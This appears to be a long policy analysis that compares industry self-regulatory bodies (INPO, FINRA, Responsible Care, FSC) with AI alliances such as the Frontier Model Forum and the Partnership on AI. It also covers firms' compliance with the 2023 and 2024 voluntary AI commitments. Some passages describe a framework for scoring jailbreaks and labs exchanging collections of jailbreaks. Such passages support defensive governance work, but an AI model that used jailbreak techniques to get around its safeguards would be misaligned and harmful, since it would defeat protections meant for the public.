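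According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and nearly 1,200 of their plants undergo outside audits. Without data for non-members, these figures are weak evidence that the programme works. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half in the decade King and Lenox studied, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

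### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electricity companies founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits it with much of the improvement in reactor safety that followed. The title refers to the risk that another meltdown at any one plant would turn the public and the government against all the companies.

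INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes engineers from other companies who can recognize a badly run control room, spends about two weeks watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe the evaluations as "intrusive" and say that companies help develop the standards but INPO makes the final decision.

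The ratings are confidential, but chief executives see one another's, and their peers' opinion matters most to them. They meet several times a year and must attend when evaluations are discussed, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two Cook reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

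A bad rating also costs money. The companies buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. A plant whose rating slips from 2 to 4 pays more without anyone having to vote for a penalty. This is useful because members of an alliance may be reluctant to expel one another.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a reactor, backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can be discreet with members that improve because those that refuse face the threat of NRC action.

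An old edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists INPO's board as 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member companies, with no outsiders. By the definitions used here, that makes INPO a firms-only alliance. It holds its members accountable to one another, but the public never sees their ratings. INPO is the best evidence that an alliance can be strict without outsiders on its board, provided that a regulator is watching.

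It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. All the operators joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common when almost every firm in a concentrated industry joins at the same time. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the institute worked but cannot show what would have happened without it. Neither body's inspections caught the acid corrosion that ate a deep cavity into the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found the cavity during repairs in 2002.

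The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted it only alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

### How FINRA works

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, has the legal powers INPO lacks. It oversees about 3,300 brokerages under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists FINRA's key features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a public agency that can direct or veto its actions. Google has proposed a body modelled on FINRA for AI.

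Compulsory membership solves the problem of the capable outsider, because a brokerage that dislikes the rules can't leave and carry on trading. Members fund the system through charges based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume, among other fees. Large firms pay the most in total but don't each get a seat.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Brokerages elect seven of the industry governors (three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large ones), and the board appoints the rest. A rule that suited only the biggest brokerages would therefore need support from governors those firms did not elect.

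To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it, takes public comments, and approves or rejects it. Once approved, the rule binds members with the force of law. The statute Thomas quotes also lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules, though the SEC rarely does so.

FINRA starts enforcement by examining its members' books and practices. If its staff find a violation, the firm can settle or contest the charge before a hearing panel. The panel can impose a fine, suspend or bar individual brokers, or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably could not put a company out of business on its own. So even under self-regulation, the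 most severe penalty depends on the public agency.

Despite these powers, critics say FINRA is too gentle. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. For example, a hypothetical firm that saved $10 million a year by not complying and paid a $5 million fine every third year would be $25 million better off after three years. Compulsory membership makes expulsion a credible threat for grave offences, but it doesn't raise the fines for ordinary ones.

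FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", applying the label to none in the first year after it gained that power. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 brokerages that seemed to deserve it, though SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities and so has an interest in finding fault. But a committee of FINRA's own board made a similar criticism in 2009, when it concluded that examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud.

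The committee also examined the case of Bernard Madoff, who ran his fraud through his investment advisory business. FINRA had authority over brokers but not advisers. An AI body that could test only the models a lab releases would have a similar gap, because a lab may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

The board's public majority may also be weaker than it looks. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, mentions concerns about "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities. Counting the seats only when an organisation is founded would not reveal this.

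### What outsiders gain from a vote

Unlike INPO and FINRA, the Global Network Initiative reserves board seats for civil society groups. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors to decide how technology companies should respond when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. Companies hold half the seats, and civil society groups, academics and investors share the other half.

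Every few years an independent assessor examines each company's policies and some of its responses to government demands. The company picks the assessor from an approved list and pays for the work. The board then votes on whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the initiative's principles and improve over time. A company that falls short can lose its membership, but no law requires it to belong. In its first decisions, published in January 2014, the board found all three founding companies compliant.

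The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, had already resigned in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It said that secrecy orders prevented the companies from telling the other members what the government had made them do, so it could no longer put its name to joint statements. It did not accuse the companies of deceiving it, but without that information it could not use its seat and vote well.

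A mixed AI alliance could run into the same obstacle. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may produce classified results. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. They propose deciding in advance which findings will be public, which only the lab will see, and which will be classified. To judge the most important cases, outside members of an alliance would need security clearances or a trusted assessor who has clearance.

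The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, gives outsiders more voting power. It sets standards for well-managed forests, and forest owners may use its label if accredited certifiers find that they meet those standards. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, each with a third of the votes. Each chamber's votes are split equally between members from richer northern countries and members from the poorer south, regardless of how many members each group has. Members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, a motion needs a majority in every chamber to pass.

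Suppose somebody proposes a ban on logging in a type of old forest, again with invented figures. In the environmental chamber 90% of the vote is in favour, and in the social chamber 80%. The economic chamber has 100 northern members, of whom 30 support the ban, and 50 southern members, of whom 30 support it. That is 30% of the northern half and 60% of the southern half:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%

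The ban averages about 72% of the vote across the three chambers, (90 + 80 + 45) / 3, but it fails because only 45% of the economic chamber's vote supports it. If 11 more northern firms had supported the ban, that share would have been 50.5% and the ban would have passed. Six more southern firms would also have been enough, since each of their votes counts twice as much.

The same rule lets environmental groups block a motion to weaken the standard, even if every company wants it, so it protects whatever standard already exists. For forests that may be acceptable, because a sensible limit on logging stays so for decades. In AI, a safety test can become useless within a year or two, and a chamber of labs could keep it in force by voting against a replacement. A mixed alliance that used chambers would have to give its rules an expiry date or let a technical body update them without a full vote.

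### How far the comparison with AI holds

The AI industry differs from these predecessors in ways that affect whether their methods would work.

| | Chemical makers | Nuclear operators | Brokers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms in the US | About 1,500 in King and Lenox's sample | A few dozen | About 3,300 | A handful |
| Measures of performance | Toxic releases and serious accidents, reported by law | Shutdowns, radiation doses and other operating records | Capital, trades, customer complaints | No settled measures of safety |
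| What one firm's disaster costs the others | A worse reputation | A share of the damages, and perhaps closure | Some loss of investors' trust | Uncertain |
| Federal regulator for the industry's main risks | Environmental and workplace safety agencies | NRC | SEC | No dedicated agency |

The small number of AI firms may help them agree on rules, but it makes it harder to learn whether the rules work. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed 23,780 yearly observations of chemical plants to detect even a weakly significant effect on accidents. If three or four labs join an alliance together, no comparable study will be possible, and the public will have to judge the rules by what the alliance does when a member breaks one.

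AI labs also compete far more directly than the nuclear companies did. Each utility usually had its own territory then, so one in Michigan could tell one in Georgia how it had fixed a valve and not lose any customers. King and Lenox list this lack of competition among the reasons INPO may have succeeded. An AI lab that explains how it made a model safer may also reveal to competitors how it made the model better.

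Another difficulty is that self-regulation can be slow to develop, while AI changes quickly. Responsible Care took 16 years to make outside certification compulsory, which is longer than any AI alliance has existed. A reactor changes little between INPO inspections, but a lab may replace its main model several times in two years. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a lab's processes and monitoring them continuously. But Responsible Care's auditors also certified processes, with no measurable effect on pollution or accidents, so this approach would need some check on results as well.

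Such a check is hard to design because there is no agreed definition of a safe model. The law made every large plant report its chemical releases, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, so researchers could show that members lagged behind nonmembers. Today outside evaluators get access to a frontier model only if the developer lets them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one model release at a time. Until a statute requires labs to report in a common form, an alliance could claim success and no outsider would have the data to contradict it.

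It is less clear whether AI labs suffer from each other's failures, as nuclear operators did. Nuclear companies share the consequences of an accident partly because the law requires it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. Nothing similar applies to AI, and a lab that suffers a scandal may lose its customers to a rival, which gives the rival little reason to help prevent it.

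But governments can make labs share the consequences. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. If labs expect one company's dangerous model to get everybody's models restricted, each will have a reason to inspect its rivals. A law that made labs share the damages would give them the same reason without a disaster happening first.

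## Who sits, votes and pays in existing AI alliances

Existing AI alliances mostly publish guidance and let members talk to one another. None yet inspects its members as INPO inspects reactors, or fines them as FINRA fines brokerages. The alliances' tax returns, board lists and annual reports still provide much of the information needed to answer the five questions about admission, votes, money, disclosure and breaches. Outsiders hold about half the board seats at the Partnership on AI and none at the Frontier Model Forum, the two main alliances.

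### The Partnership on AI

The technology companies that founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on its board, and they have roughly kept that promise. In December 2025, seven of the board's 17 members worked for Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. An eighth, the computer scientist Lama Nachman, is best known for her work at Intel. The other nine came from two universities, the BBC, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brookings Institution, the Ford Foundation and three smaller organisations.

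If the board decides by simple majority, the companies need only one or two outsiders' votes to pass a motion. In the Forest Stewardship Council, by contrast, the environmental chamber can block any motion.

Companies and foundations both fund the partnership. Readers can't tell from its tax return how much each donor gives, because US law lets a charity keep donors' names out of the public copy. The proportions matter because, if the eight companies supplied 80% of the budget, nine outside directors could outvote them and then have to look for new funding.

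The Partnership on AI admits a broad range of organisations. In 2024 it reported 126 partners in 16 countries, and most of these partners have never trained a frontier model. It publishes guidance that partners are not obliged to follow. This includes a framework for AI-generated media (February 2023), which OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to back, and guidelines on AI and jobs (June 2023). In October 2023 it put guidance on releasing large models out for public comment. Its most concrete product is probably the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. The partnership introduced the database in 2020, and it moved to a separate nonprofit in 2022.

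A Policy Steering Committee also advises the partnership. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* names the committee's first 19 members, among them an OECD official, a European standards official and the heads of several rights groups. Only five worked for Microsoft, Apple, IBM, Mastercard or Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The partnership in turn informs its partners and policymakers, but a lab can disregard the committee without breaking any rule.

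Two members left the partnership in 2020. One was Baidu, which had joined in October 2018 as the partnership's first Chinese company. Press reports attributed its departure to the cost of membership in a difficult year, but worsening relations between the US and China may also have played a part.

In a resignation letter published that October, the digital rights group Access Now said civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking. It also said its own membership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Unlike the Electronic Frontier Foundation at the Global Network Initiative, it did not complain of missing information.

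Access Now gave another reason, which is weaker evidence against the partnership. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and disagreed with assessing and managing their risks instead. A body that includes companies selling such technology was never likely to adopt a ban. The ACLU also campaigns against police use of facial recognition, yet it had a seat on the board at the end of 2025, so rights groups evidently disagree about whether such seats are worth having.

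The partnership was still running in 2026, with most of the largest US developers on its board. OpenAI and Google both had seats, but when they wanted common safety standards for frontier models, they began planning a new body with Anthropic. This suggests that they see the partnership as a place to discuss good practice and would rather set tests elsewhere.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum has far fewer members. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed six for a congressional subcommittee in June: the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024 (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). His list included neither SpaceX, which signed the White House Accord alongside several of these companies, nor any Chinese developer.

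An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum first has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model more practically than the 2023 announcement did, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in January 2027 would have to beat only models already in wide use in January 2026, so a lab several months behind the leaders could qualify.

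The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* adds safety requirements. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support research that includes third-party evaluations. It must also have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", though a process that has never delayed a deployment could meet this requirement. The company must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

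These criteria exclude any lab that publishes nothing about safety, but they cover only admission and set no penalty for a member that later weakens its reviews.

The firms hold all the voting power. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, a copy of the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, describes one class of voting members and says each member appoints one director. The return reports five voting directors, four of them "independent", which roughly means that the Forum does not pay them or do business with them. These four are therefore almost certainly the representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the fifth is Meserole, whose salary the Forum pays.

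The Frontier Model Forum's board had six company representatives by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Four of them work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's tax return for its first year lists directors as working an average of one hour a week for it. A head of global affairs can pass on a concern but usually cannot stop a training run, whereas the chief executives on INPO's board can order a plant manager to fix a problem.

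One person, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton, sits on the boards of both the Forum and the Partnership on AI.

#### What the members pay for

A flat fee of $500,000 per member would explain three figures that the Frontier Model Forum has reported, though the Forum may charge in some other way. Membership dues made up $2 million of its $2,001,096 income in its first tax year, which would be $500,000 each from four members. The tax return also shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum in June 2024. The Forum reports revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, which would be the same fee from six members.

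If that is the fee, expelling a lab would cost the Forum a sixth of its income and save the lab $500,000 a year.

The Forum spent about $1.03 million in that first year. Roughly a fifth went on lawyers, 16% on advertising and less than $4,000 on conferences and meetings, which is not unusual for an organisation writing its founding documents. It reported having no whistleblower policy, though it may have adopted one since. In the two financial years the annual report covers, 55% to 61% of spending went on programmes.

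The research money is mostly in a separate AI Safety Fund of $12 million, which came from the four founding companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions by the nonprofit SecureBio that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. Outside researchers and government bodies can also use the test, although they have no seat in the alliance.

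The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. This gave the companies whose models the grantees test more say over who receives the remaining money. Nothing in the second round suggests that they used this influence to avoid awkward research, since the topics included biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish a harsh result.

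#### What members tell each other, and what they tell everyone else

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. They cover topics such as how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and when a result should trigger extra safeguards. One brief from March 2025 divides the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Developers have good reasons to withhold some results, because a detailed account of what a model got right could itself serve as instructions, but the brief also means that the firms proposed the limits of their own disclosure.

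The briefs are advice. The Forum came closest to a shared measure later in 2026, when it released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each one from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

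A jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic would score 0 on the first point if criminals can already buy the same attack on the black market. One that makes the model as capable as a version with no safeguards would score 3. The first point also limits the scores on the other three, so an attack that offers nothing new can't rank as critical just because it is easy. The Forum invited outside comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. Its members decide what to do with the comments.

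The Frontier Model Forum does its most distinctive work in private. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many exchanges have taken place. The Forum plans a pilot with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers.

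This exchange could prevent harm. If a user finds a wording that makes one company's model explain how to attack a power station, the same wording may well work on other companies' models, and a warning lets those companies block it the same day. But the exchange isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because members warn one another as colleagues and no one questions or judges the company whose model failed. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a set time after the event.

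### The advisers who never appeared

In July 2023 the Forum's founders promised to set up an advisory board of outsiders "over the coming months" with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". According to Google's announcement, they also planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks on the design of the Forum".

Ten months later, in May 2024, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* still scheduled the advisory board for "the coming months" and the consultation for "the coming weeks". It changed one phrase, so that the consultation would now be "on the work of the Forum". By then the Forum had a board, a director and a membership test, so there was less left to design. In September 2024, Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* promised a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society, but that sentence had been removed by September 2026. The annual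 report lists six directors and no advisers.

Most likely, the Forum never set up the advisory board. The board could have met informally, but such boards exist partly to reassure the public, so an industry body would have little reason to hide one.

The Forum's promise to consult outsiders on its design is harder to judge. The Forum has held working groups every two months with outside biosafety experts, and its annual report thanks people in academia, civil society and government for their time. It has therefore asked outsiders about particular technical questions, but this does not amount to the promised consultation, which would have let them ask for votes, published minutes or penalties before the founders settled the design.

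### Sharing information about copied models

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the Forum to tell each other about rivals trying to copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. Labs often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when an outsider does it on a large scale, against the terms of service.

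Meserole presented this to Congress as a security problem. He argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. He warned that a foreign developer could catch up faster and pass the results to state hackers, and that if it released the student model openly, criminals could use it without safeguards. He also said that efforts to protect US critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action on distillation.

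City AM describes the same cooperation as a way to protect the companies' "commercial edge". Cheap Chinese models put pressure on prices, and OpenAI has warned the US government that distillation could reduce the industry's revenue.

The two purposes, safety and revenue, can call for different priorities. If a rival distils a model, adds good safeguards and sells access at half the price, the original developer still loses sales, but most of the safety argument disappears. If a Forum member instead trains and releases its own open-weight model, as Meta did with Llama, nobody has copied anything, but users can strip out the safeguards, so Meserole's worry about open release applies. A body concerned only with safety would treat the second case as more urgent, while one concerned only with revenue would give priority to the first.

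A purely commercial motive doesn't explain the Forum's record as a whole. Only one of its 18 briefs is about distillation, and most of the others deal with testing, biology and cybersecurity, where members have few sales to protect. The purposes probably overlap, and the commercial one makes cooperation easier. A lab that warns its rivals about someone copying models helps protect its own prices as well as theirs, so it has little reason to free-ride. Responsible Care may have followed the same pattern with accidents and pollution. The Forum's success in sharing information about copying is therefore weak evidence that its members would share information that embarrassed them.

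If several leading labs block a customer at once, that customer may have nowhere else to go, which also raises a question for competition law. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### Three alliances with a different membership

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including CERN, NASA, the US National Science Foundation, chip makers, about 20 universities and the Partnership on AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not among them. The alliance promotes open models and builds shared tools for testing them, and it planned a governing board and a technical committee to set standards for its projects. Its members are different kinds of organisation, but they joined to support a common cause and may therefore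 have similar interests. For example, a university that wants free access to model parameters is likely to vote the same way as a company that gives them away. Meta also joined the Frontier Model Forum six months after the launch.

The Coalition for Secure AI, formed in 2024, includes Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety*. It works on tracing where the components of an AI system come from, helping security staff choose defences, and developing a checklist and scorecard for managing risks. These tasks are narrow and practical, and companies profit from doing them well because insecure products lose customers. Peter Wood, chief technology officer of the recruitment firm Spectrum Search, worried that nobody was clearly accountable and that large companies might write guidelines that smaller ones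 could not afford to follow. The risk to smaller companies grows if buyers start to demand a good score on the coalition's scorecard.

The World Economic Forum's AI Global Alliance has a steering committee of 15, according to the Forum's *Our Partners*. Five are ministers from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates or professors from Oxford and Tsinghua. The other ten come from companies, two of them from Google. Civil-society groups belong to the alliance, but no charity or campaign group has a seat on the committee. The committee advises on the alliance's reports and reviews them, so ministers have less power over OpenAI there than in their own parliaments.

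Counting the seats of these bodies next to those of the two older US organisations shows how little the split reveals by itself:

| Body | Seats | From companies | From elsewhere | What its decisions can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA board | 22 | 10 | 12 | Bind, fine and expel brokerages, under the SEC |
| INPO board | 14 | 14 | 0 | Rate plants, with effects on insurance |
| Partnership on AI board (December 2025) | 17 | 7 or 8 | 9 or 10 | Issue guidance |
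| Frontier Model Forum board (2025) | 6 | 6 | 0 | Issue guidance and run a private exchange |
| AI Global Alliance steering committee | 15 | 10 | 5 | Advise on reports |

Outsiders can vote in AI alliances whose decisions don't bind the labs, but they have no vote in the Forum, where labs exchange sensitive information about their models.

### The case for a closed membership

Defenders of the Forum would say this is deliberate, because people who have built a frontier model know which tests are easy to game and will speak more freely about a weakness if only five other companies hear of it. They would add that it is risky to send a working jailbreak to a charity that has a publicity department and no security clearance. Meserole made a related argument to Congress, saying that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch".

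The record partly supports that claim. Rivals do share collections of jailbreaks, which would have been hard to arrange in a body of 126 partners. The record on speed is less impressive. The Forum took 20 months from its launch to reach an information-sharing agreement, although its four founding members had created it partly for that purpose. Within months of the testimony, three Forum members were planning a new institution anyway.

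When the Forum began, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan saw practically no chance that "diehard competitors" would agree on a useful solution and get it adopted everywhere, in both open and closed models, according to ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*. She was too pessimistic about agreement, since a May 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus among the firms on when a model's biological abilities call for more safeguards. She has been right about adoption so far, because nothing the Forum publishes binds even its six members, let alone developers in other countries. Litan thought that companies might at least find solutions that governments could later enforce, which is perhaps the most realistic hope for a body like this.

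Critics usually object that companies buy their votes with dues while outsiders can only advise. Adding a few professors to the Forum's board would address that objection but do little for safety, because the board has no published power to punish members. Outsiders would gain more from the right to see what members share with each other and to ask why a company had not acted on a warning. A small group with security clearances could do this without exposing jailbreaks to the public, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify excluding all outsiders.

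### What members might have done anyway

Records of seats and spending cannot show how a lab would have behaved without the alliance. The Forum claims a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer will test for and how it will respond. But Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum hired its director, and OpenAI followed that December. The Forum's first brief on what a framework should contain came out in November 2024. The Forum may have made later frameworks better or more alike, but its members had begun writing them before it could advise them.

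A company must already have safety reviews to be admitted, so members may well be more careful than outsiders even if joining did not change them. King and Lenox separated the effect of joining from such existing differences for chemical plants, but nobody can do that here because there are only six members and no comparable figures for any of them.

Amazon and Meta offer the closest thing to a test of whether membership changes a company's conduct, because they joined after the founders and their conduct before and after can be compared. The Forum announced their membership on 20 May 2024. The next day, both companies signed a pledge at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and both published one that month. The pledge is a simpler explanation for the frameworks than membership, though the Forum may or may not have contributed.

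## Whether firms kept the promises they signed together

Amazon and Meta published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, as anyone can check. In the same pledge, they promised not to release a model whose dangers they could not contain, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether they are keeping that promise. Researchers have graded companies on their joint promises several times since 2023. They cannot compel companies to answer questions, so their grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

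### Turning a promise into a score

Before grading a promise to "protect children," graders must decide what would count as keeping it. They do this by writing a rubric, a list of narrower questions with the evidence they will accept for each.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on the promises that the Biden administration obtained from them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments, which the paper divides into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, it splits the promise to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) into secure storage, access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insiders who might leak them. A company that documented two of the three scored 67% on that promise.

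Two researchers independently marked every company on every indicator, 480 marks each. They agreed on 76% of the marks and settled the rest with their co-authors. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

This method gives a zero when a company discloses nothing, so a lab with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a lab that leaves its weights on an unprotected server. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that publishing too much detail about security could help a thief. A zero therefore means that the public has no evidence the company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it.

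The method can also be too generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other actions worked against those steps.

### The White House promises of 2023

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

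The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. Half of them made no models that generate either, and got most of their points here because they had nothing to label. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%, higher than on any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes a technical standard for documenting where images and recordings came from. This is modest evidence for alliances, since a company can keep a promise more easily once its industry has agreed on how to do so.

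All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, but that is advertising as much as disclosure.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17%, while its results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the first calculation and 100% in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence that they had kept this promise. Some of them probably had good security and preferred not to describe it.

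That excuse doesn't apply to the next-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies have good reason to advertise these rewards, since people can't claim a reward they don't know about. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

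The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Members got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but removing that point would narrow the gap by only about 3 percentage points. More importantly, all six were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the study cannot separate the effect of the Forum from whatever made those companies sign early. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, but one small company is too little evidence to tell. The Forum also admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, which gives its members an advantage on a rubric based on public documents.

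It is also unclear whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the pledge, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft, which scored 80% and 73%, declined to comment, while Inflection said its commitments remained. Whether a company reaffirms the pledge therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it has kept it.

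### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They promised to assess their models for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

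Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as failing to honour the commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six firms without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It leaves IBM and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, off both its list of firms with frameworks and its list of firms without.

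About 60% of the signatories kept the part of the promise that is easiest to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test when the deadline arrived and found that most of the original 16 had not kept the full promise. It included Meta among them, so it did not consider publishing a framework enough.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded what the 12 frameworks contain. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

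These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They also offer a fairer comparison, based on the best provision any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. A company that copied all of these provisions would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can easily read their rivals' published policies, so technical difficulty can't explain the whole gap. The Frontier Model Forum already advises its members on what a framework should contain, and would be an obvious body to help them close it.

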